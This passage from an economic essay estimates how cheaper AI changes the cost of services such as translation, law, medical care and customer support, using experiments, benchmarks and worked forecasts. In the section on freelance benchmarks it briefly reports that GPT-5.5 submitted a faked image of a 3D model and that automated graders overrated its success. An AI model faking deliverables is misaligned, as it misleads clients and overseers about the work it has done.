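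Suppliers can also turn local work into shared work. Some electrolyser makers sell the stack and its supporting equipment as one standard package, which leaves less to design at each site. An AI company could similarly build one connection to a widely used hospital records system and sell it to every hospital that uses that system.

### When computing became cheap and banking did not

Banks are a useful precedent because so much of their work is processing information. According to the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* (1999), a teller transaction cost between 90 cents and $2, compared with 40 cents at a cash machine and about 5 cents online. Yet Federal Reserve economists Allen Berger and Loretta Mester found that the banking industry's cost per unit of output had risen.

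This was partly because customers used the cheaper service more. They withdrew cash more often, wanted machines in more places and came to expect the machines to do more. If a customer who made two teller transactions a month at $1 each switched to six machine withdrawals at 40 cents each, the bank's monthly cost would rise from $2 to $2.40. The customer would get a more convenient service, but cost statistics might not show that.

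Banks didn't save much labour at first either. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Together these changes would have cut the number of urban tellers by only about 7%. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and other products.

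The number of full-time tellers in the United States did eventually fall, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Oks attributes the fall mainly to mobile banking. Cash machines took over some of the work inside a branch, but the bank still had to pay for the building and the rest of its staff. Mobile banking let many customers stop visiting branches altogether, and the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009. Citibank made its first big investment in cash machines in 1977, more than 30 years before the lasting decline in teller jobs began.

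Across finance as a whole, customers seem to have gained little from cheaper computing. *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2015) calculates the cost of moving money between savers and borrowers and managing their assets. Over 130 years, the annual cost was 1.5 to 2% of the assets involved, and Philippon (2016) updates the figure to around 2%. An experience curve fitted to this record would have a learning rate close to zero, even though the volume of business grew enormously.

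The London Review of Books' *Must Do Better* reports similar results for Europe. In Britain the cost rose from about 1.3% in 1950 to 1.8% in 2007. The article suggests that senior employees took much of the gain from better technology as higher pay. By contrast, power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%, and according to Bessen, competition passed the saving on to buyers.

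Telecommunications followed computing much more closely. The Boston Fed reports that the cost of transmitting data fell by 90% between 1980 and 1999, or about 11% a year. The computing power of an average PC rose elevenfold between 1986 and 1995 while its price fell, so computing became at least 23% cheaper a year on average. Even though machines mostly provide this service, its costs fell only about half as fast as the cost of computing. However, the periods differ, and the comparison leaves out phone companies' other costs.

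Phone companies had several advantages over banks and hospitals. They could carry another call without hiring anyone, callers could hear at once whether the connection worked, and few people cared whether a person or a machine connected them. Some of the human work moved elsewhere. Bessen notes that businesses with automated phone systems employed fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists.

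### Grading a sector

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any service.

- How much of the cost pays for information work, such as reading, writing, calculating or giving advice? Without robots, AI cannot directly save more than this.
- Does someone have to be physically present? Car repair, surgery and home care all need a person on site.
- Does the law require a licensed person, and who pays for mistakes? A firm may have to keep a professional on the job even when AI does most of the work.
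- How easily can someone check the result? A bookkeeper can compare a ledger with bank statements in minutes, but checking legal advice may take almost as long as writing it.
- Do customers want a person, even at a much higher price? What they say at first is a poor guide. Oks quotes a 1977 report that most customers at one New York branch preferred to queue for a teller rather than try the new cash machines.

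It is better to estimate the exposed share, which is the share of total cost spent on information work that none of the other four conditions requires a person to do. Scoring each answer and adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single barrier can keep a person in the job. A licensing rule, for example, still applies when the work is easy to check.

The rest of the cost will probably rise with wages. If wages grow 2% a year faster than inflation, work that people still do will cost 22% more in ten years, after inflation. AI would then have to remove about 18% of a service's present cost to keep the total from rising.

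The table applies this to six services. It assumes that AI takes over the whole exposed share within ten years and costs nothing to run, and that the remaining work gets no more efficient. The shares are guesses, and a forecaster should replace them with figures from firms' accounts.

| Service | Information work | What keeps people involved | Exposed share | Cost in ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
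| Translation for a firm's internal use | 90% | Occasional checks | 80% | 24 |
| Bookkeeping for small firms | 85% | Unusual cases, final approval | 60% | 49 |
| Legal advice for businesses | 80% | Licences, liability, difficult checks | 40% | 73 |
| Hospital care | 35% | Physical work, licences, liability | 20% | 98 |
| School teaching | 60% | Supervision, parents' preferences | 10% | 110 |
| Home care | 10% | Physical work, wish for company | 5% | 116 |

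The translation and bookkeeping forecasts would still show large savings if the exposed share were somewhat lower. Hospital care is close to the 18% threshold, so a small error could change the forecast from a slight fall in cost to a rise. For teaching and home care, wage growth matters more than any change in the price of AI.

The exposed share can also change abruptly when customers bypass the existing organisation, as they did with bank branches. If businesses began to accept legal advice that no lawyer had reviewed, and regulators allowed it, the exposed share for legal advice might rise from 40% to 80%, and the cost of that advice in ten years would then be 24 instead of 73. Nobody can reliably predict when such a change will happen, so a forecaster should calculate the cost with and without it and give each outcome a probability.

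## Checking the forecast against what services cost so far

AI of a given ability has become several times cheaper each year. If that were the main influence on the cost of services, translation, programming, legal advice and medical paperwork should already be noticeably cheaper for customers. Evidence on this is thin because most researchers have measured how much working time AI saves. Few have measured what providers spend, and even fewer have measured what customers pay.

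A time saving usually lowers the customer's price by a smaller percentage. Suppose AI cuts the time a professional spends on a job by 30%, and that time makes up half of the provider's cost. The provider's cost falls by 15%. If the provider passes half of that saving on to the customer, the price falls by about 7.5%. Assuming a 30% price cut would overstate the fall by a factor of four.

The capability-adjusted index by Zhang and colleagues is a moderate measure of the price of AI itself. It falls 3.4-fold a year, so prices halve in about seven months and fall 13-fold in 25 months.

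### Translation

In a 2024 experiment, the economist Ali Merali gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks and access to language models trained with different amounts of computation. For each tenfold increase in training computation, the translators finished 12.3% faster and graders rated their work higher.

In the earlier example of the translation agency, a 12.3% time saving would cut the translator's charge from $240 to $210. Even if the agency passed on the full saving, the customer's bill would drop only from $400 to about $370. Three such savings, which would take a thousandfold increase in computing, would cut the translator's time by a third and the bill by about a fifth. The models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may let translators skip some checks. Merali also set the translators' pay, so the experiment includes no market price.

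In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. They estimate that the United States would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. This suggests that customers replaced some paid translation with a free service, but employment figures don't show what the remaining customers pay.

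A translation agency's costs can also fall by more than its translators' hours do. Agencies commonly pay less per word for correcting a machine's draft than for a fresh translation. If correcting takes nearly as long, the agency saves money mostly by paying translators less per hour.

### Software and research

Two randomised experiments found opposite effects of AI on programmers' productivity. In one, which covered 4,867 developers at three companies, those given access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, completed about 26% more tasks than those without it. In the other, which METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. Using AI made them 19% slower, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

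Both experiments used tools that AI companies have since replaced, so neither is a good guide to what programmers can do in late 2026. METR's finding about the developers' beliefs still matters because much of the newer evidence relies on people estimating their own savings.

Some of the most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report that tracks how often the company's AI agents complete tasks its researchers give them. The success rates in the table are from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two columns show how many attempts it would take, on average, to get one success if every attempt had the same chance.

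| Time a person would need | Success, March | Success, October | Attempts per success, March | Attempts per success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 7.7 | 2.9 |

If the cost per attempt had stayed constant, the cost of a success would have halved for the shorter tasks and fallen by more than 60% for the longer ones. But researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and may simply have learned to avoid the ones that agents fail. Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

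Spending rose over the same months. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), valued the median researcher's use of agents at just over $600 a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. According to The Rundown AI, the figure was $2,400 a day by October, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace of growth. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

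Capability-adjusted AI prices roughly halved between March and October, while OpenAI used far more AI. It is unclear whether a research result became cheaper, because runtime and spending measure activity rather than results, and OpenAI pays its own computing costs, not list prices. Researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, though the choice was hypothetical.

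People also still do part of the work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Scientists outside AI companies describe the same shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of more than 600 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a larger backlog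 of untested hypotheses.

Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saved seven hours. The respondents came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users, and METR's study of programmers shows that such self-estimates can be very wrong.

The growing backlog is probably better evidence, because it's awkward to report about a tool one likes. It also shows why time saved can overstate the fall in cost. Suppose a study costs $100,000, half for analysis and writing and half for experiments. If AI cuts the cost of the first half by 20%, the study costs $90,000. But if faster analysis sends more proposals to the same laboratory, the study may wait longer for its experiments, and laboratory time may get more expensive.

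None of this evidence includes what customers pay for software. The most dramatic claims tend to concern single tasks. *How enterprises put AI to work*, published by OpenAI, which sells the tool, reports that Virgin Atlantic's engineers now restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. Even if this is accurate, and such restructuring made up 5% of the airline's software budget, the budget would fall by at most 5%.

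### Law

In a randomised experiment from 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues asked 127 law students to complete six realistic assignments with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a specialised legal AI tool or without AI. AI substantially raised productivity on most of the assignments, by 34 to 140% with o1-preview. Those gains would cut the time needed for the same work by 25 to 58%.

That is a large effect on how long the work took, but the students who did it had no clients and no liability. A law firm would have to add a partner's review, which might take as long as before. Legal teams have adopted agents quickly since then. OpenAI reports that weekly users of its Codex agent grew 108-fold in corporate legal work after February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Engineers had started earlier, so the legal figure probably reflects a very small number of initial users. Growth in use is also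 not evidence of lower fees.

### Medicine

Doctors spend much of their day writing notes, and an AI scribe drafts them from a recording of the appointment. In a trial at UCLA in late 2024, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other had no clear effect.

For a doctor who writes notes for two hours a day, a 9.5% saving is about 11 minutes a day. At $150 an hour and 20 working days a month, that time is worth about $570 a month, before subtracting the scribe's subscription. Vendors usually charge a monthly fee per doctor, so cheaper tokens lower the clinic's cost only if the vendor cuts that fee. The clinic also can't easily turn 11 minutes into revenue. Unless the doctor fits in another patient, the benefit is that the doctor finishes work earlier.

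Image reading has produced a bigger saving. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI sorted the images by risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. If reading were 20% of the cost of screening, the total would fall by about 9%, before counting the cost of the AI and of treating the extra cancers. Patients would save little, since they pay little or nothing for screening. The health service would keep the money or use it to shorten queues.

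The AI in the Swedish trial was a specialised image model, so its cost can't be estimated from token prices. The trials in law and medicine also tested particular tools over a limited period. Forecasters need to know how the time saved grows as AI gets cheaper, but these trials can show only how much time those tools saved.

### Pricing AI and people on the same work

Some tests compare the cost of AI and people on identical paid tasks, but the result depends on which costs are counted. In the best-known result, OpenAI's GDPval found that models were about 100 times cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) explains that this figure counts only the models' running time and list prices. When the cost of expert review and repairs was included, GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper.

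The models have since improved. In updated GDPval results, the best model's work was at least as good as the expert's on about 74% of tasks. If the model costs $1 and the expert redoes the other 26%, the earlier formula gives

$1 + $86 + 0.26 × $361 = $181

That is half the $361 cost of the expert working alone. The comparison with GPT-5 slightly overstates the improvement, because the 74% includes ties, which the earlier calculation counted as failures. Still, nearly all of the improvement comes from better work rather than a lower price for the model.

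GDPval also leaves out much of a normal job. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that the models get one chance at each assignment, whereas real work involves revisions and has to fit in with other people's. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that scientists follow up on AI output after about a third of their requests. Someone also had to write each GDPval brief and gather its files, and the comparison doesn't count the cost of that labour.

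Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test. In the latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These scores rank models against one another, so they don't show how often a client would accept the work. But they suggest that a buyer could switch between these three models with little loss of quality, which should limit what their sellers can charge.

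The Remote Labor Index is a harder test and closer to a real market. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which reviewers judged the AI's finished work "at least as good as the professional's", in the words of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

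The highest share of freelance jobs completed by AI agents rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The capability-adjusted price of AI fell about 2.5-fold over those nine months, so the completion rate improved faster than the price. Part of the gain may have come from a better setup. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the agents had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft.

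*AI打工大排行* (2026), an account of the July results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the most that each model could spend on a project. It puts the total value of the projects at over $144,000, or about $600 each. Dividing each model's spending cap by its success rate gives an upper limit on the AI cost of one acceptable result.

| Model | Cap per project | Success rate | Cap divided by success rate | Break-even cost of an attempt |
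|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 16.1% | $932 | $97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $602 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $794 | $38 |

If the agents spent up to their caps, none was cheaper than a freelancer. They may have spent less, so the last column is more useful. It is calculated for a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. With Fable 5, the client avoids the freelancer's $600 fee on 16.1% of projects, so an attempt saves money on average only if it costs less than $97, including the client's time spent checking the result. One hour of checking by a manager who costs $100 an hour would exceed that limit.

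AI could not have done this checking reliably. 新智元 reports that the test's makers tried automated graders, which overrated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

A client who could tell in advance which projects suit AI would do far better, because on those projects even $150 spent on AI would replace a $600 fee. The first real savings may therefore come from learning which jobs to delegate, and each firm has to learn that largely for itself.

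The July result is incomplete because US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its success rate would have been 14.6%. The projects are also self-contained and come with a finished brief, so the test leaves out the work of agreeing with a client on what they want.

More recent models still fall short on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Such a score can overstate the saving, since a colleague may need to redo work that meets two thirds of the requirements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the successors of those two,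 and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How much of the saving reaches the customer

Pass-through is the share of a provider's saving that reaches customers as a lower price, and it depends first on competition. If every firm in a crowded market cuts its cost by $10, rivals will undercut anyone who keeps the old price, so most of the $10 reaches customers. If only one firm adopts AI, the other firms' costs still set the market price, and the adopter can keep the saving. Lower costs at early adopters are therefore poor evidence that prices will soon fall.

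A firm without competitors also passes on something. Suppose it sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs it c dollars. Its profit is

(p − c) × (100 − p)

which is highest when p = (100 + c)/2. If AI cuts the unit cost from $40 to $20, the best price drops from $70 to $60, so half of the saving reaches customers. Other patterns of demand give other shares.

Lawyers' billing methods complicate this. Take a job that used to need ten hours at $400 an hour and, with AI, needs six.

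| | Before AI | Hourly, same rate | Hourly, higher rate | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Client pays | $4,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Firm earns per hour | $400 | $400 | $500 | $667 |

At an unchanged rate, hourly billing gives the client the whole saving, although people often blame it for keeping legal fees high. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for hours they actually work, even if AI has made the work faster. The firm, however, loses $1,600 of revenue. Unless it has other work waiting, it either has little reason to adopt AI or raises its rate. A fixed fee gives the firm a strong reason to save time, but the client saves nothing at first. Competition for the next contract may then bring the fee down, so fixed fees could lead to lower prices in the long run.

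In medicine, insurance weakens the link between providers' costs and prices. Suppose an insurer pays 80% of a $150 appointment and the patient pays the rest. If AI saves the clinic $10 and the insurer's agreed fee stays at $150, the clinic keeps the full $10. If the fee drops by $10, the patient saves only $2 and is very unlikely to change clinics for that. Where the law fixes fees, as it does for German notaries, providers can't compete on price.

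Employees can receive part of the gain too, though they seem to have received little. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect. In 2023 and 2024, AI tools saved users about 3% of their time on average, and users received only 3 to 7% of that gain as higher pay.

Customers should benefit soonest on freelance marketplaces, where thousands of sellers compete and no insurer pays the bill. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. Clients moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the posted hourly rate became a better predictor of who got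 hired. Education, work history, ratings and the rest of a freelancer's profile together lost about 7.8% of their predictive power.

This looks like growing price competition, which makes pass-through more likely. But the average bill also falls when clients choose cheaper freelancers, even if no freelancer has cut a rate, so it doesn't measure the price of a given job. The cheaper freelancers' work may also be worse. The effects are small next to the 13-fold fall in AI prices that the yardstick implies for the last 25 months of the study.

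Spending can rise while services get cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours. Many of these may be new kinds of projects, so their budgets can't show whether older kinds of projects got cheaper.

### What official price indexes can pick up

Official indexes show that American consumer prices for services rose in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and by more than goods prices. But the services total is a poor check on the forecast, because rent, transport and medical care dominate it and AI does little of that work. A forecaster has to look at narrower indexes, and at how statisticians build them.

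To track prices, a statistical agency needs to price the same service repeatedly, which is harder for lawsuits than for haircuts because every lawsuit is different. The Eurostat and OECD guide to services price indexes describes several solutions. In model pricing, a firm estimates each period what it would charge for the same hypothetical job. In time-based pricing, the agency tracks hourly rates.

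With time-based pricing, an index can rise even as the client's bill falls. In the legal example with an unchanged rate, the bill falls by 40% and the index doesn't change. With the higher rate, the bill falls by 25% and the index rises by 25%. Model pricing would catch both declines if the firm updates its estimate of the hours, but a firm that just adds 3% to last year's answer on the form will hide them.

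Changes in quality can make a price index misleading in either direction. If a translation now arrives in an hour instead of three days, customers get more for their money, but the index may not adjust for speed. If the agency has quietly stopped checking its translations, customers get less, and a lower price would appear in the index as a saving even though the service is worse. Statisticians can estimate the value of a faster processor from the prices of many models, but they have no comparable data on how carefully somebody read a contract.

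The gap between price indexes and what customers pay is largest when customers switch to a new service. Suppose 100 customers each pay $400 for a translation, and seven of them switch to an AI service that costs $1. The average price paid by the 100 customers falls 7%, to $372. The translation index stays at $400 because it tracks the agencies' prices and counts the AI service as a different product. If half the customers switched, the average would fall by about half, and the index might still not change.

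A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by comparing similar services that differ in their exposure to AI. Written translation and courtroom interpreting both depend on language skills, but AI can take over far more of the written work. Suppose the price of interpreting rises 3% a year and the price of written translation rises 1%. The 2-point gap is a rough estimate of AI's effect, even though neither price fell. This estimate would still leave out customers who had switched from an agency to a chatbot, so the forecaster should also count how many translation jobs agencies sell.

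### Whether it is too early to tell

The usual reply to weak evidence is that new technologies take time to have an effect. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not drive half of American factory machinery until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers had a similar lag. American service productivity did not surge until after 1995, more than two decades after the first microprocessor.

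Early statistics can also understate productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms have to spend heavily on redesigning work and training staff, and that accounts mostly don't record this as investment. If a firm's staff spend 5% of their time on this work, measured productivity drops by about 5% at first, even though that time is a valuable investment.

These lags are real, but they support forecasts of slow cost declines more than forecasts of fast ones. If law firms need 20 years to reorganise, a forecast that legal advice will halve in price by 2031 is probably wrong, however cheap AI becomes. A forecaster who uses the lag to explain the small effects so far should also apply it to the next five years.

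AI may well spread faster than electric motors did. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from OpenAI's September report shows the median researcher's daily use of agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. But most service firms will adopt agents more slowly than these researchers, who build AI for a living and didn't need approval from a client, insurer or regulator.

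After four years, costs in a sector that AI will eventually change a great deal can look much like costs in one that it won't. We guessed earlier that 40% of the cost of legal advice is exposed to AI. If firms have automated a tenth of that share so far, the cost falls by 4%. But if wages have risen 2% a year faster than inflation, the remaining work costs 8% more, and the total is still up by about 4%. In home care, where AI has replaced almost nothing, the total would be up by about 8%. Ordinary differences between the two trades could easily hide that gap.

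Firms that reorganised around AI early offer a better test than sector averages. If delay is the explanation, their costs should already be well below their rivals', even if their prices aren't. If their costs have hardly moved after two or three years, the residual cost isn't falling, and the forecast won't change when the rest of the sector catches up.

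## A worked forecast for customer support, and how to test it

Customer support is a good service on which to try the whole procedure because companies answer millions of similar enquiries, record how each one ends and increasingly buy AI by the resolved enquiry instead of by the token. The forecast covers web chat in the United States and runs to December 2029. Its unit is a settled enquiry, where the customer doesn't come back about the same problem.

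### What a human answer costs

ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026), based on a survey of 207 organisations, puts the average cost of an incoming call at $7.20. This is 23% more than the cost of a web chat, so a chat costs about $5.85, which is the figure used in this forecast. *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (Moncus, 2024) gives a median of $13.50 for phone, chat and email. The two sources probably count overheads differently, so a company should use its own accounts.

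Answers from human agents have been getting more expensive. destinationCRM's *The Shifting Costs of Customer Contacts* quotes an earlier ContactBabel figure of $3.64 per chat in 2015, which implies a rise of about 4.4% a year before adjusting for inflation. ContactBabel's principal analyst, Steve Morrell, attributed the early increases to the success of self-service, presumably because customers were solving the easy problems themselves.

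### What vendors charge and what their AI settles

Fin, an AI agent that answers customers directly, charged $0.99 per outcome in May 2025, according to Poyar (2025) in *Intercom's decisive bet on AI*, and the same price in September 2026, according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*. Over those 16 months, the capability-adjusted price of AI fell about fivefold. A rival agent from the software company Salesforce costs $2 per resolution, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*.

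Buyers did get a better product for their 99 cents. Poyar reports that Fin settled about 25% of conversations at first and 56% by May 2025. Intercom, Fin's developer, reported 67% in March 2026, and Salesforce (2026), which has since bought Intercom, reported 76% in September. Little of that improvement seems to depend on which language model Fin uses. In vendor tests that CX Foundation (2026) reports, Fin's own model settled 73.1% of enquiries, and three leading general models settled between 69.6% and 71.1%.

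These rates probably overstate the AI's performance. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer requests no further help after the AI's last answer, and Fin bills for "assumed" resolutions as well as confirmed ones. A customer who gives up and phones instead can therefore count as a resolution. The averages also cover only companies that chose the product. In ContactBabel's survey of American organisations, 18% of web chats involve no human agent, up from 6% in 2020.

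*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an early system, involving 647 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. For 302 of them, an AI agent answered standard enquiries while the worker supervised and took over when necessary. The other 345 answered everything themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the AI, and of those it took on, it finished 35% without help. At those rates, AI alone would settle about 2% of all chats.

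Chats that the AI finished alone were 65% shorter than similar chats with a person. But chats took 19% longer than if a person had handled them from the start when the problem was beyond the AI, and 41% longer when the customer had become frustrated. A cost forecast would count the chats that the AI finished alone as a pure saving, even though customers rated them 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. Those customers came back no more often.

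Repeat contacts are common whether a person or an AI answers. On Taobao, 43% of chats were followed by another about the same issue within seven days, and the AI agent made no clear difference to that rate overall.

### What AI does for the people who answer

AI also helps human agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support to small American businesses. Their employer introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Only two trainers were available, so agents in the same team got access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The study compared each agent's change after getting access with changes among agents who didn't have it yet.

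Agents had been resolving 1.97 enquiries an hour, and the assistant added 0.30, or 15%. Less skilled agents gained 30%. The best agents gained little speed, and their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. This is useful because, by industry estimates, 60% of agents leave each year.

A 15% rise in output per hour cuts labour per resolution by 13%. If pay is three quarters of the cost of a contact, the contact gets about 10% cheaper.

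In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of a similar assistant among 5,940 new Taobao agents in early 2024 found much smaller gains. Access shortened chats by 1.1% overall and by about 4.1% for agents who used it. Ratings improved, but repeat contacts didn't change. Taobao chats averaged under eight minutes and followed set procedures, so the assistant had less to speed up than at the American software firm, where chats took about 40 minutes and consisted mostly of diagnosis. The tool was also optional, and agents used it in only about a fifth of chats.

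### Cutting staff and hiring again

Few companies had turned these savings into smaller teams by late 2025. Of 321 service leaders Gartner surveyed that October, 20% had cut agents because of AI. Gartner reports that 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers, and that 42% were hiring for new AI-related jobs. By April 2026, Gartner put the share that had made or planned such layoffs at 31%.

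Some of the companies that cut jobs have since hired again or cancelled the cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but it began recruiting human support agents again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia linked 45 job cuts to a new voice bot, then reversed them weeks later, in August 2025, when staff reported that calls were rising. The Washington Times (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Careerminds of companies that had laid off staff because of AI, in support and elsewhere. Roughly a third had rehired for a quarter to a half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some spent more on rehiring than they had saved.

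Announced job cuts therefore overstate savings. Suppose a company dismisses 100 agents who cost $40,000 a year each, then rehires 40. The announced saving is $4 million a year, but the rehired staff cost $1.6 million of that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that replacing an agent costs $10,000 to $20,000, which adds $400,000 to $800,000 for 40 agents. The first-year saving is therefore at most $2 million, before paying for the AI.

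### Three years ahead

The components add up as they did for the $100 service, except that some customers come back:

cost per settled enquiry = [s × a + (1 − s) × h + k] / (1 − r)

- s is the share of chats that AI settles without a person.
- a is the price of an AI resolution.
- h is the cost of a chat that a person handles.
- k is the upkeep of the AI system, spread over all chats.
- r is the chance that a chat leads to another about the same issue.

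When r is 40%, settling an enquiry takes an average of 1.67 chats, assuming a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

Choosing the share s takes the most judgement. The high-cost case assumes that ContactBabel's figure keeps rising by two points a year, as it did between 2020 and 2026, and reaches about 25%. The low-cost case assumes that the average company does almost as well as Fin's customers say they do now. The middle case draws on a Salesforce survey, cited in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, in which adoption of AI agents in customer service grew from 39% in 2025 to 66% in 2026. If two thirds of chats went to an agent that settled 70% of them, AI would settle nearly half of all chats.

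As AI takes the easy enquiries, the ones left for people get harder. Suppose the hardest enquiry costs three times as much for a person to handle as the easiest, with the rest spread evenly between them. If AI handles a share s of enquiries, starting with the easiest, the average enquiry left for people costs (1 + s/2) times the average over all enquiries. Raising s from 18% to 45% therefore increases the average cost of a human-handled enquiry by about 12%, before any rise in pay.

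The cost of upkeep is a guess. Clark points out in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that companies also pay for software to coordinate the AI, find the right documents and enforce rules. Three people paid $100,000 a year each to maintain a system that handles a million chats a year would add 30 cents per chat.

| | Now | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
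| Share AI settles alone | 18% | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| Price of an AI resolution | $0.99 | $0.50 | $0.99 | $2.00 |
| Yearly growth in pay | | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Further saving from AI help for agents | | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Cost of a human-handled chat (calculated) | $5.85 | $6.92 | $6.82 | $6.79 |
| AI upkeep per chat | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Chance of another contact | 40% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
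| **Cost per settled enquiry** | **$8.79** | **$4.04** | **$7.50** | **$11.08** |
| Change by December 2029 | | −54% | −15% | +26% |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation. At 2.5% annual inflation, the middle case's 15% fall is a real fall of about 21%. The chance that the cost lands between the outer cases is roughly 90%. This is a judgement, based on the fact that reaching either outer case would require every input to move the same way. Starting from Moncus's $13.50 instead of $5.85 would make the middle case a fall of 19%, before inflation.

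The cost of a human-handled chat is almost the same in all three cases. In the low-cost case, pay grows slowly and AI helps agents more, but agents handle only the hardest 30% of enquiries. Extending the 4.4% yearly rise since 2015 would give a similar figure, $6.66.

Even if AI were free, the middle case would fall only to $6.76 per settled enquiry. A naive forecast, in which the whole cost falls 3.4-fold each year with the price of AI, gives 22 cents in December 2029, about a thirty-fourth of the middle case.

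The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its low-cost and high-cost values.

| Input changed | Result at low-cost value | Result at high-cost value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share AI settles alone | $5.42 | $8.75 | $3.33 |
| Chance of another contact | $6.92 | $8.18 | $1.26 |
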